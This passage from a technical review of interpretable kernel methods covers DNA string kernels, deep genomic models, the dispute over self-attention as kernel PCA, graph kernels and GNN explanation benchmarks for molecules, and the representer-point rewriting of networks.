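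To check whether clusters are stable, analysts often cluster many random subsamples of the data and count how often two items that share a cluster in one run also share one in another. They can repeat this with different starting points and values of γ. Items almost equally far from their two nearest centres are the most likely to switch clusters, so explanations of their membership are the least reliable. In the example of the four corners, there are two equally good ways to pair neighbours with the Gaussian kernel, so the clusters could change from run to run, while the squared dot product gives only one best clustering.

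Stable clusters can still be based on the wrong features. If a hospital prints text on all its X-rays, the text will appear in every subsample, so clusters based on it will look stable. Finding such a problem requires changing the suspected feature and keeping the rest the same, as Kauffmann and colleagues did when they added a logo to every truck.

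## String kernels and deep models for DNA sequences

Kernels on lists of numbers often have feature spaces too large to inspect. For DNA and proteins, which are written as sequences of letters, some kernels have features that biologists can look up one by one. They can then explain the same model by its training sequences or by short patterns of letters.

### One weight per substring

Leslie, Eskin and Noble (2002), in *The Spectrum Kernel*, compare two sequences by their k-mers, or substrings of length k. The feature map counts how often each possible k-mer occurs in a sequence, and the kernel is the dot product of the two lists of counts. With k = 3, GATTACA contains GAT, ATT, TTA, TAC and ACA, while ATTACC contains ATT, TTA, TAC and ACC. They share three substrings, each occurring once in both sequences, so the kernel value is 3.

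Write N_a(x) for the number of times the substring a occurs in x. A kernel machine's sum over training sequences can then be regrouped:

Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x) = Σ_a w_a N_a(x), with w_a = Σ_i α_i N_a(x_i).

Suppose the training sequences are GATTACA, with a dual weight of +1, and ATTACC, with a dual weight of -0.6. ATT, TTA and TAC occur in both, so each has weight 1 - 0.6 = 0.4. GAT and ACA have weight 1, and ACC has weight -0.6. A new sequence, CATTACA, shares four substrings with the first training sequence and three with the second, so its score is 4 - 1.8 = 2.2. Adding up the weights of its substrings also gives 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.2.

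Both explanations are exact, but ATTACC counts heavily against the new sequence in the list of training sequences, while nothing counts against it in the list of substrings. This is because CATTACA doesn't contain ACC, the only substring with a negative weight.

DNA has only 64 substring weights when k = 3. Leslie and colleagues used the table of weights mainly for speed, since a program can score a sequence by sliding a window along it and looking up each substring's weight. They tested the method on 33 protein families, where the task was to recognise distant relatives. It performed about as well as PSI-BLAST, a widely used search program, but worse than a support vector machine whose kernel came from a statistical model of each family. They suggested that the most important substrings might interest biologists, but left this for later work.

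### Patterns with gaps

Much of the later work concerns regulatory DNA, which helps switch genes on and off. Proteins called transcription factors bind to it at sites 6 to 20 letters long. Long k-mers should describe the longer sites best, but each one is rare. In *Enhanced Regulatory Sequence Prediction Using Gapped k-mer Features*, Ghandi, Lee and colleagues (2014) trained on 2,500 regions with an average length of 316 letters. These regions contain about 770,000 windows of ten letters, fewer than the 1,048,576 possible 10-mers. If the letters were random, a given 10-mer would occur 0.7 times on average, which is too few to estimate its weight reliably.

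The gkm-SVM classifier uses patterns with gaps instead. Each pattern spans l positions, of which only k must match. With l = 10 and k = 6, a given pattern would occur about 190 times in the same data.

The program doesn't need to list these patterns. If two words of length l differ at m positions, they share C(l - m, k) patterns, one for each way of choosing k of the l - m matching positions. With l = 10 and k = 6, identical words share 210 patterns, and words with one, two, three and four mismatches share 84, 28, 7 and 1. The kernel sums these counts over all pairs of words, one from each sequence, and then normalises the result so that every sequence has a similarity of 1 to itself.

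The table gives the AUC of three models for separating regions bound by a protein from other DNA. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random bound region above a random unbound one. CTCF is a transcription factor with an unusually long binding site, and EP300 is a protein found where several transcription factors act together. The position weight matrix contains a score for each letter at each position of a binding site.

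| Protein | Ungapped k-mers | gkm-SVM | Position weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.912 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| EP300 | 0.932 | 0.947 | – |

These differences matter when bound regions are rare. In a test with 100 unbound regions for every bound one, 59% of gkm-SVM's hits were correct, compared with 36% for ungapped k-mers, at a threshold that finds half of the regions bound by CTCF. gkm-SVM also did better than ungapped k-mers on almost all of 467 human datasets from ENCODE, a project that maps functional DNA.

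For CTCF, the most accurate model was a matrix, which was also the easiest model to read because it has only 19 positions with four scores each. But a single matrix describes only one kind of binding site, and gkm-SVM beat the best available matrix in almost all the other datasets. Ghandi and colleagues attribute gkm-SVM's advantage to its ability to detect other proteins that bind nearby.

### Scoring a change of one letter

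The score of gkm-SVM can also be regrouped, apart from the normalisation and the offset, as a sum of one weight for each ten-letter word in the sequence. The full table has about a million weights, too many to read, but explaining a single mutation requires only a few of them.

In *A method to predict the impact of regulatory variants from DNA sequence*, Lee, Gorkin and colleagues (2015) score a mutation by how much it changes this sum and call the result deltaSVM. When the substrings are ten letters long, changing one letter affects at most ten of them. In the earlier three-letter example, changing GATTACA to GATTCCA replaces TTA, TAC and ACA, whose weights add up to 1.8, with three substrings of weight zero, so the score falls by 1.8.

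Experiments that mutate DNA letter by letter can test these predictions. For an enhancer (a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity) of the gene ALDOB, deltaSVM's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the changes in activity measured in living animals. CADD, the next best of the methods compared, reached 0.45, and three measures of how well evolution has preserved each letter reached 0.31 to 0.39. The predictions depend heavily on training the model on the right type of cell. Shigaki, Adato and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of multiple epigenomic marks improves prediction of variant impact*, also found that combining several kinds of measurements of how cells package and mark their DNA helps.

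In another experiment, the weights were more reliable in the core of a binding site than farther from it. Researchers measured the activity of 5,000 sequences containing a binding site for AP-1, a common transcription factor, and trained gkm-SVM to separate the 1,000 most active from the 1,000 least active. The k-mers that distinguished the two groups overlapped the AP-1 site. When the researchers mutated some of the sequences, the model predicted the loss of activity from changes in the core of the site, but its predictions were less accurate farther from the core and poor for most changes more than two letters outside it.

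Ren Lab's *Download deltaSVM from GitHub* provides a broader check. The group trained models for 533 transcription factors, tested 129 of the models on measured differences in binding between two versions of a sequence, and kept the 94 that passed its accuracy threshold. About a quarter of the tested models failed, even though each was trained to predict the binding of a single protein.

### Credit for single positions

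GkmExplain (Shrikumar, Prakash and Kundaje, 2019) gives each position in a sequence a share of the score. It compares every word in the sequence with every word in each support vector, and divides the similarity of each pair equally among the positions that match. With l = 10 and k = 6, each position in a perfect match receives 210/10 = 21. With one mismatch, the nine matching positions each receive 84/9, or about 9.3, and the mismatched one receives nothing. GkmExplain then multiplies these shares by the support vectors' dual weights and adds them up at each position, so the totals across positions sum to the score without its offset.

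GkmExplain and deltaSVM are closely related. If we ignore the normalisation, the effect of replacing a letter is exactly k times the difference between the new and old letters' credits at that position. In a single perfect match with k = 6, for example, changing one letter lowers the similarity from 210 to 84. This loss of 126 is six times the letter's credit of 21.

DeltaSVM and GkmExplain differ most when a binding site can have more than one letter at a position. If A and G work equally well there, changing A to G has no effect, so the deltaSVM score is zero. GkmExplain still assigns importance to the A because it helps the sequence match the support vectors. DeltaSVM is therefore the right choice for studying that mutation, and GkmExplain for finding which letters the model used.

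In simulated DNA with known planted patterns, GkmExplain found the patterns accurately and ran orders of magnitude faster than SHAP. It also works for models that put a Gaussian kernel on top of the gapped one, even though these models have no exact table of word weights.

### Overlapping words

Individual weights are hard to interpret because neighbouring k-mers overlap. Every TT inside a sequence ends one 3-mer and starts the next. If we add 1 to the weight of every 3-mer ending in TT and subtract 1 from the weight of every 3-mer starting with TT, the score therefore stays the same for any sequence that doesn't start or end with TT. Two models could make almost the same predictions even though ATT looks important in one table of weights and TTA in the other.

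Positional oligomer importance matrices deal with this problem for kernels that also depend on where a pattern occurs. According to *ML2Motif*, they are based on the weighted-degree kernel, which counts matching substrings of up to a maximum length at the same position in both sequences. This kernel suits signals with a fixed location, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins RNA. The model's score is a sum of weights, one for each substring at each position.

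The importance of a pattern at a given position is the average score of random sequences that contain it there, minus the average score of all random sequences. Suppose a model of three-letter sequences gives a weight of 1 to GA at position 1 and to AT at position 2, and zero to everything else. A random sequence scores 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.125 on average.

| Pattern | Own weight | Average score with pattern | Importance |
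|---|---|---|---|
| A at position 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| GA at position 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| GAT at position 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.875 |

GAT is the most important pattern, even though it has no weight itself, because it contains both words that do. The weights affect importance only through the model's scores, so two tables of weights that give every sequence the same score also give the same importances. Importance also depends on how the random sequences are drawn, and the letters in real DNA are not independent.

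The matrices soon become too large to read, with about 17 million entries for patterns of up to eight letters in a sequence of 200. This may be why *SVM2Motif* refers to the "black-box character" of support vector machines with this kernel, even though every weight is available. One such machine performed best in a comparison of 19 models for finding where genes start. *SVM2Motif* tries to condense what such a machine has learned into a few patterns, and Shigaki (2024) developed gkmPWM to do something similar for models based on gapped k-mers.

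### What changes with a deep network

A deep network for DNA usually learns its own patterns during training. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides small tables of scores, called filters, along the sequence, and later layers combine the results. Several filters may each detect part of the same binding site. So the network has no fixed list of features, and no finite list of feature weights that add up to the prediction.

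The effect of a mutation can also depend on letters far away. Except for the normalisation, gkm-SVM simply adds the weights of two sites 200 letters apart. A network can respond only when both sites are present, or respond fully to either one. In the second case, changing one site at a time has no effect, so an explanation based on single changes would show neither site as important.

A deep network can learn combinations that a sum over short words can't express. DeepSEA, an early network from 2015, predicted the binding of transcription factors more accurately than gkm-SVM. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of measurements of gene activity and DNA packaging. It matched or beat the best earlier models in nearly all of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations.

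Deep networks have not always been better at scoring mutations. The 2018 study *A novel k-mer set memory (KSM) motif representation improves regulatory variant prediction* represents a binding site as a set of k-mers. This representation was better than features from two early networks, DeepSEA and DeepBind, at predicting which variants change regulatory activity. Those networks are far behind current ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about deep models today, but it shows that a model with readable features could still compete on this task three years after DeepSEA.

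### What researchers recover from deep models

The most direct way to examine a network is to change each letter of a DNA sequence in turn and record the network's prediction. Researchers tested this on a variant in the gene PEPD, where people have either C or T and the two versions differ in how accessible the DNA is to proteins. They used a network trained to recognise enhancers in melanoma cells and tried every single-letter change in the sequence around the variant. Only a change to T at the variant's position raised the prediction significantly, and it appeared to create an AP-1 site. This is good evidence for that variant, but one example can't show how often the method works.

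Changing several sites together can reveal interactions. In a sequence of 2,048 letters, researchers scrambled every combination of one, two or three AP-1 sites, 100 times each, and ran the results through a deep network. The prediction fell quickly towards its level for shuffled DNA as they scrambled more sites. The number of combinations grows too fast to test them all, so researchers can instead run many randomly mutated copies of one sequence through the network and fit a simple model to the network's predictions. The simple model's weights are readable, but they approximate the network only for sequences similar to the original.

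Checking such explanations is difficult because nobody knows all the patterns that matter in real DNA. Finding a known binding site supports an explanation but doesn't show what the method missed. Researchers therefore also use simulated DNA with planted sites, but simulated sequences are usually simpler than real ones, and a network may not use every planted site.

Some tools also display a network's attention weights. In late 2025, researchers studying glioblastoma, a brain cancer, combined such displays with mutation scores from fine-tuned DNA models and linked 1,352 mutations to patients' survival. Even if these links are real, they don't show that the attention displays are faithful, because the mutation scores don't depend on the displays.

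### Does self-attention perform kernel PCA?

Self-attention is the part of a transformer, the most common type of network for language, that combines information from different positions in a sequence. At each position, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Write q for a query, z_1, …, z_N for the keys and v_1, …, v_N for the values. The output for q is

h = Σ_j [k(q, z_j) / g(q)] v_j,

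where k(q, z) = exp(q·z/√D), D is the length of the lists q and z, and g(q) = Σ_j k(q, z_j). The function k is a valid kernel, so the output is a weighted sum of similarities. But the sum runs over positions in the current sequence and not over training examples.

Teo and Nguyen (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, argue that this sum gives the query's positions on the kernel components of the keys. They divide the feature map of each key z by g(z), centre the results and run kernel PCA on them. If a_dj is the weight of key j in component d, the query's position on that component is

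Σ_j [k(q, z_j) / g(q)] · (a_dj - ā_d) / g(z_j),

where ā_d is the average of the component's weights. This has the same form as attention, with (a_dj - ā_d)/g(z_j) in place of number d in the value v_j.

The algebra shows that attention would perform kernel PCA if it had these particular values. But a transformer learns its values in training, and Teo and Nguyen acknowledge that they have not proved training leads to the values they predict. Exact agreement seems impossible in the first layer of an image transformer, because the value at a position depends only on that position and its patch of the image, while the predicted value depends on the keys of the whole image.

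Their case therefore rests on two experiments with a small image transformer. In the first, they measured a projection error, the average of ‖φ(q)‖² - ‖h‖², where φ(q) is the rescaled query in feature space. The error fell during training, as it should if the network were learning kernel PCA. In the second, they calculated the component weights from the learned values and checked whether the centred kernel matrix rescales each component's weights by a single factor, as it would for an eigenvector. The factors differed by almost zero, compared with a reported average eigenvalue of 40.07.

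Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, dispute both results. They reproduced the falling error with Teo and Nguyen's code, but found that Teo and Nguyen had plotted its logarithm without saying so and had omitted a scaling factor from the calculation. After correcting this, they found that ‖φ(q)‖² was around 0.001 and ‖h‖² was orders of magnitude larger. A projection can't be longer than the vector it comes from, so these outputs can't be the projections that Teo and Nguyen describe. The error fell mainly because the outputs became shorter.

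The reported eigenvalues didn't replicate either. In ten image transformers, Sarıtaş and Yıldız found average eigenvalues between 0.00003 and 0.00007, which differ from the reported ones by a factor of around a million. They standardised the keys first to avoid numerical problems, but this changed some values by a factor of five at most. With eigenvalues this small, differences close to zero are no evidence of a match. Eigenvectors that they had distorted with noise gave a similar-looking plot.

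An eigenvalue of 40 is impossible under Teo and Nguyen's definitions. A key's similarity to itself is at least 1, so g(z_j) is at least 1 too. Before centring, each entry of the kernel matrix is k(z_i, z_j)/(g(z_i)g(z_j)). The terms k(z_i, z_j)/g(z_i) add up to 1 across a row, and dividing each by g(z_j) can't increase it, so every row of the matrix adds up to at most 1. No eigenvalue can therefore exceed 1, and centring can't raise this limit.

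Working backwards from the values is also a problem, because it requires inverting the centring matrix, which has no inverse. A computer may still return an answer because of rounding, but a list of equal numbers will usually dominate that answer. The centred kernel matrix turns such a list into zeros, so the factors could all come out near zero for almost any values.

Sarıtaş and Yıldız also compared the learned values directly with the values kernel PCA predicts. In 114,000 comparisons across the image models, the two never matched within a small tolerance. The table shows four looser measures of similarity, each with 1 as a perfect match. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities between positions, so it doesn't require the components to be in the same order.

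| Measure | Ten image models | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, columns in original order | 0.09–0.15 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Cosine, columns in best order | 0.29–0.32 | 0.21–0.57 |
| Linear CKA | 0.05–0.11 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Kernel CKA | 0.25–0.32 | 0.28–0.45 |

The abstract gives 0.32 as the highest cosine, but this covers only the image models. Among the language models, MiniLM had the highest, at 0.57. These cosines are hard to interpret because Sarıtaş and Yıldız give no figures for random values and don't mention allowing for flipped signs, which are arbitrary in kernel PCA. Linear CKA is more informative because flipping or rotating the components doesn't affect it, and it never exceeded 0.13. This is strong evidence against Teo and Nguyen's claim about trained transformers. They don't seem to have published a reply.

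Sarıtaş and Yıldız don't reject every kernel interpretation of attention. They contrast the claim with 2023 work by Chen and colleagues, who relate attention to a similar decomposition for kernels that need not be symmetric. Chen and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes the network towards this decomposition, so they don't need to assume that ordinary training finds it.

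## Graph kernels and graph neural networks for molecules

Chemists describe a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Graph kernels count small structures in the neighbourhood of each atom. They can't slide a window along the graph as a string kernel would, because a graph has no first position or reading direction. Graph neural networks use these neighbourhoods too but learn how to combine them, which usually makes their predictions harder to trace back to particular groups of atoms.

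### Relabelling atoms by their neighbours

The Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel, which Shervashidze and Borgwardt introduced in 2009, first labels each atom with its element. In each round, every atom gets a new label combining its current label with those of its neighbours. The kernel is the dot product of two molecules' label counts over all rounds. This equals the number of pairs of atoms, one from each molecule, that have the same label, summed over the rounds (*Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, 2021).

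Ethanol and dimethyl ether have the same formula, C₂H₆O, but different structures. Without the hydrogens, ethanol is C-C-O and dimethyl ether is C-O-C.

| Label | Ethanol | Dimethyl ether |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 2 |
| O | 1 | 1 |
| C next to C | 1 | 0 |
| C next to C and O | 1 | 0 |
| O next to C | 1 | 0 |
| C next to O | 0 | 2 |
| O next to two C | 0 | 1 |

Before any relabelling, the similarity between ethanol and dimethyl ether is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, because each has two carbons and one oxygen. After one round the molecules share no new label, so the total stays at 5. Ethanol's similarity to itself is 5 + 3 = 8, and dimethyl ether's is 5 + 5 = 10. Dividing 5 by √(8·10) gives a normalized similarity of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. More rounds can only lower this value, because atoms with different labels never get the same label again, so the total stays at 5 while the self-similarities grow.

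The kernel has a strict criterion for a match. *Message Passing Graph Kernels* (2018) criticises it because a small change to the edges can give atoms completely different labels, even if their neighbourhoods remain very similar.

### One weight per neighbourhood

A classifier with this kernel has one weight for each label, by the same regrouping as for substrings of DNA. Suppose a model has no offset and two training molecules, ethanol with a dual weight of +1 and dimethyl ether with a dual weight of -1. The weights for C and O cancel. The three one-round labels from ethanol each have a weight of +1, and the two from dimethyl ether, "C next to O" and "O next to two C", have weights of -2 and -1.

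Methanol (C-O) is an alcohol like ethanol, but its score is -1. The training molecules show only that methanol is slightly more similar to dimethyl ether (5) than to ethanol (4), while the label weights show which atom is responsible. The oxygen adds 1, as it should for an alcohol, but the carbon subtracts 2, because a carbon whose only neighbour is oxygen occurs in the ether and not in ethanol.

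This model has only seven weights, but real data produce thousands. MUTAG, a standard dataset for graph kernels and graph networks, contains 188 compounds, about two-thirds of them mutagenic in a bacterial test. Researchers often treat the nitro group, a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens, as the known cause. With two rounds of relabelling, these three atoms alone have six different labels, and the group also changes the labels of nearby carbons. To find how much a nitro group adds to the score, a chemist would have to add up the weights of all these labels.

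As with overlapping substrings, different tables of weights can give every molecule the same score. For example, adding 1 to the weight of C and subtracting 1 from the weight of every one-round label centred on a carbon leaves all scores unchanged. Among such tables, training favours those with small weights, so it usually spreads the credit for a group over several rounds.

MUTAG is also a poor test of whether a model has found the chemical group that makes a compound mutagenic. Its compounds come from a 1991 study of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so a nitro group alone can't separate the two classes. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, warn that the labels may depend on subtler factors, which makes the correct explanation uncertain. The mutagenicity dataset that Baehrens and colleagues used is much larger than MUTAG.

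### Exact Shapley values for molecules

Chemists often store neighbourhoods in a fingerprint, a list that records whether each one is present (1) or absent (0). They usually compare fingerprints with the Tanimoto kernel, which divides the number of shared features by the number found in at least one of the two molecules. If each label in the table above is a feature, ethanol and dimethyl ether share two of seven, so their similarity is 2/7, or about 0.286.

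A linear kernel on fingerprints also gives one fixed weight per feature, but *Interpretation of Ligand-Based Activity Cliff Prediction Models* notes that the Tanimoto kernel does not. Its denominator depends on both molecules, so the effect of a feature depends on which others are present. Feldmann and Bajorath (2022), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for support vector machines with Tanimoto kernel*, therefore use Shapley values. The Shapley value of feature f is

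Σ_S [|S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {f}) - v(S)),

where n is the number of features, S runs over all subsets that don't contain f, and v(S) is the similarity computed from the features in S alone.

The number of subsets doubles with every feature, so computing this sum directly is usually infeasible. But the Tanimoto similarity of a subset depends only on how many shared and how many differing features it contains. Subsets with the same two counts have the same value, so the program can compute that value once and multiply it by the number of such subsets. For two molecules with 30 shared and 40 differing features, the Shapley value of a shared feature requires 1,230 combinations of counts instead of about 6 × 10²⁰ subsets. Within each of these two groups, all features have the same Shapley value. Features that neither molecule has get zero.

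For ethanol and dimethyl ether, each shared feature gets +0.332 and each differing feature gets -0.076, and the values for all the features add up to 0.286. To get the Shapley values for a support vector machine's score, the program multiplies the feature values for each support vector by its dual weight and adds up the results, with a separate term for the offset.

Feldmann and Bajorath tested the method on 287 compounds that bind to the adenosine A3 receptor and 287 random compounds. The exact values had a median correlation of only 0.682 with SHAP's estimates, whereas the correlation for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, was 0.996. When mapped onto the atoms of two active compounds, the exact values highlighted ring systems that resemble adenosine, which naturally binds to the receptor. They explained much less for random compounds, where the features contributed -0.36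 on average and a constant that is the same for every compound contributed -2.4.

Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023) extended the method to the Gaussian kernel in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*. On the same compounds, described by 5,487 features, the correlation between the exact Shapley values and the SHAP values was only 0.120. They conclude that chemists need exact values to explain support vector machines.

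However, the gap also reflects a difference in how the two methods remove features, not just estimation error. SHAP replaces a removed feature with values from other compounds, as Feldmann and Bajorath point out, whereas the exact methods leave it out. Mastropietro and colleagues also set the similarity to zero when no features are left. This is an odd choice for a Gaussian kernel, because two items with no features to distinguish them are at distance zero and should have a similarity of 1.

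The choice has large effects. With I shared and D differing features, their definition simplifies to

1/(I + D) for a shared feature, and 1/(I + D) - (1 - exp(-γD))/D for a differing one.

With γ = 0.01, the value they used for their predictions, ethanol and dimethyl ether have a similarity of 0.951. Each shared feature gets a Shapley value of +0.143 and each differing feature gets +0.133, so even the differing features count toward similarity. The same is true at this γ for any two molecules with fewer than 100 features between them, and the average in their data was roughly 55. If the similarity without features is set to 1 instead of 0, as in the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, each shared feature gets zero and each differing feature gets -0.010. Both sets of Shapley values are exact.

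Other studies found that accurate models can have very different explanations. *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations decouple feature attribution* (Roth and Bajorath, 2024) reports exact Shapley values for four kernels. The models were consistently accurate, but their explanations for the same compounds were mostly different. *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2025) compares two ways of calculating Shapley values for each of four types of model. Across ten protein targets, with between 1,305 and 3,858 active compounds each, the alternative explanations agreed only slightly. The paper recommends checking any explanation against a second method.

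### One step of message passing

A graph neural network gives each atom a list of numbers, or vector, and updates it from the vectors of its neighbours. A simple version of this message-passing step is

h′_v = ReLU(W₁h_v + W₂ Σ h_u),

where h_v is the vector of atom v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂. After several steps, the network combines the vectors of all atoms, for example by adding them up, and passes the result to a classifier.

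Suppose carbon starts as (1, 0) and oxygen as (0, 1), and both matrices leave vectors unchanged. The oxygen in ethanol becomes (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). A carbon in dimethyl ether becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), so these two atoms get the same vector even though their Weisfeiler-Lehman labels differ. If W₁ instead doubles an atom's own vector, the five distinct neighbourhoods in the two molecules all get different vectors.

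*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that if a network that combines neighbours gives two graphs different vectors, Weisfeiler-Lehman relabelling distinguishes them too. A network with enough layers can match the relabelling test if it never maps different neighbourhoods to the same vector or different collections of atoms to the same total. The paper's network, GIN, is designed to meet these conditions.

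Both methods fail to distinguish some molecules, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl. Decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbons, and every round of relabelling gives them the same label counts. No standard message-passing network can distinguish them using only their atoms and bonds.

A network can separate the same molecules as the kernel and still be much harder to interpret. With the doubled W₁, the totals are (7, 3) for ethanol and (6, 4) for dimethyl ether. The kernel has a separate count for each of the five neighbourhoods, but in the network every neighbourhood adds to the first number and most also add to the second. A classifier's weight on the first number therefore doesn't correspond to any one substructure. Real networks use longer vectors, but each further step mixes them again.

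### Tests with known answers

Proszewska and colleagues tested whether explanation methods can undo this mixing. Using 50,000 real molecules, they trained networks on seven tasks with simple rules, such as detecting boron, finding an indole (a pair of fused rings) or deciding whether a molecule has more than four rings. The correct explanation is the set of atoms that makes the answer "yes". If the pattern is absent, no atom should stand out.

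The table shows average scores for GIN, the paper's most accurate network. The first column is the probability that a method ranks an atom in the pattern above one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The second is the share of pattern-free molecules in which no atom's score is an outlier.

| Method | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
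| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| DnX | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The first three methods, which use gradients or similar signals passed back through the network, were generally best at finding patterns. However, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients also singled out atoms in most molecules without a pattern. PGMExplainer and SubgraphX rarely did this but were worse at finding real patterns. A method that gave every atom the same score would get 0.5 and 1, so the second column is only meaningful together with the first. Single atoms were the easiest patterns to find and rings the hardest.

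An explanation method may score low even when its explanations are correct, because the network could be using something other than the planted answer. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and *BAGEL* (2022) both raise this objection. Proszewska and colleagues tested it by replacing the important atoms with carbon. GIN's F1 score, measured against the original labels, fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, so the network clearly depended on those atoms. For a set of patterns known to cause false alarms in drug screening, it fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%. The network probably also used other features in that task, and an explanation that correctly identified them would receive a lower score.

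Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoid the problem by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one chemical pattern without rings and works like a logic circuit. A message is a product of three terms, one for each of the two atoms and one for the bond, so it is zero unless all three match. The final layer checks whether at least one atom meets every condition. The networks made no errors in tests on millions of molecules, including, for each network, more than 5 million without its pattern.

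GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two widely used methods designed for graph networks, mostly did no better than chance. Integrated gradients did best, but its success depended on whether the final layer took the maximum over atoms or used a smooth formula with output between 0 and 1. Networks with either version classified every test molecule correctly. With the maximum, integrated gradients ranked all pattern atoms above all others in every test molecule for only one of the 14 networks, compared with 11 with the smooth formula.

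Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from zero to the real input, and its remaining errors come from that path. In one molecule, a carbon outside the pattern had no effect on the prediction, but it changed the gradient at half-scaled inputs, which correspond to no real molecule. The carbon therefore received more credit than an NH₂ group that belonged to the pattern. Matuszek and colleagues then added redundant messages to another network without changing its predictions on real molecules, and the credit spread to atoms outside the pattern.

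For molecules without the pattern, nearly every method scored perfectly on the hand-built networks, including integrated gradients, which had scored 0.39 on the trained ones. The hand-built networks output exactly zero for these molecules, while a trained network can still respond slightly to fragments that look like the pattern. Some of the spurious highlights in the earlier test may therefore accurately describe the trained network. Matuszek and colleagues caution that their networks show that a method can fail, but not how often it fails on trained networks.

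### Graph kernels inside networks

Some researchers have put kernels inside the networks. GCKN (2020) lists the paths of a given length that start at each node. It represents them with a Gaussian kernel and combines the results for each node, as *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) explains. An approximation keeps these representations to a manageable length. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Graph Representation Learning* (2023), networks based on the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel are a special case of GCKN.

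KerGNN, from 2022, compares the neighbourhood of each node with small graphs, called filters, learned during training. It uses a random walk kernel, which counts the walks two graphs share. Ethanol and dimethyl ether have five matching pairs of atoms and four matching pairs of one-bond walks (two from C to O and two from O to C), so their similarity is 9. Their self-similarities are 11 and 13, which gives a normalised value of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel after one round. The walk kernel gives the higher value because a bond can match even if the atoms around it differ.

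*Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024) says that the filters make KerGNN more interpretable, since people can look at them like the filters of an image network. But being able to see a filter doesn't show that it is important to the model. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, tested this by randomly changing the filters' nodes or edges, each with a probability of one half, and recomputing how important each part of the input was to the model. These explanations changed little. Many filters also responded to the same graphs, so they were partly redundant. The same was true of GKNN, from *Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (2021), whose filters are ordinary graphs, while KerGNN's can have fractional nodes and edges.

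This is fairly strong evidence against interpreting the filters as the concepts behind a prediction. It would be stronger if Proszewska and Siddharth had also reported how much the predictions changed, because an explanation can highlight the same atoms for different reasons.

The same researchers then designed XGKN, which counts only walks that start at the central node and uses a simpler classifier. The table compares the explanations with the expected answers. Each score is the number of nodes in both, divided by the number in at least one. The first two datasets are artificial graphs with planted shapes.

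| Model | BA-2motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG | Accuracy on MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 81.5% |
| KerGNN | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 81.9% |
| GKNN | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 75.7% |
| XGKN | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 84.2% |

GIN has no interpretable parts, but with integrated gradients its explanations were better than KerGNN's on both artificial datasets. XGKN improved on KerGNN and reduced the problems with the filters, but on BAMultiShapes even its explanations overlapped only modestly with the planted shapes. The scores are somewhat inflated for all four models, because Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off for important nodes that gave the best match with the expected answers. The MUTAG column provides little evidence about the explanations, since the expected answer is uncertain and the models' scores are almost the same.

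A simpler hybrid keeps the network's features and changes only the final classifier. *GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that predicts with a weighted average of similar training examples, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A chemist could look up the molecules behind a prediction, and none would count against it because of a negative weight. But like other lists of similar examples, this list would not show which atoms make the molecules similar.

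## Trained neural networks rewritten as kernel machines

In most deep networks, a squared penalty on the linear last layer makes the prediction a weighted sum over training examples, as in the dog-or-fish classifier. Some researchers rewrite the whole network as such a sum, because gradient descent builds every layer's parameters by adding up the gradients of training examples. The sum can match the network's output exactly but, as in the three-point model, it does not necessarily show the effect of removing an example.

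### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derived the sum for the last layer. Write h(x) for the features that reach this layer and θ for its weights for one class, so that the class has the score f(x) = θ·h(x). Suppose that training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ‖θ‖².

When training has converged, the gradient with respect to θ is zero. By the chain rule, the loss on example i has the gradient L′_i h(x_i), where L′_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. This gives

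(1/n) Σ L′_i h(x_i) + 2λθ = 0.

Solving for θ and taking the dot product with h(x) leads to

f(x) = Σ α_i h(x_i)·h(x), with α_i = -L′_i / (2λn).

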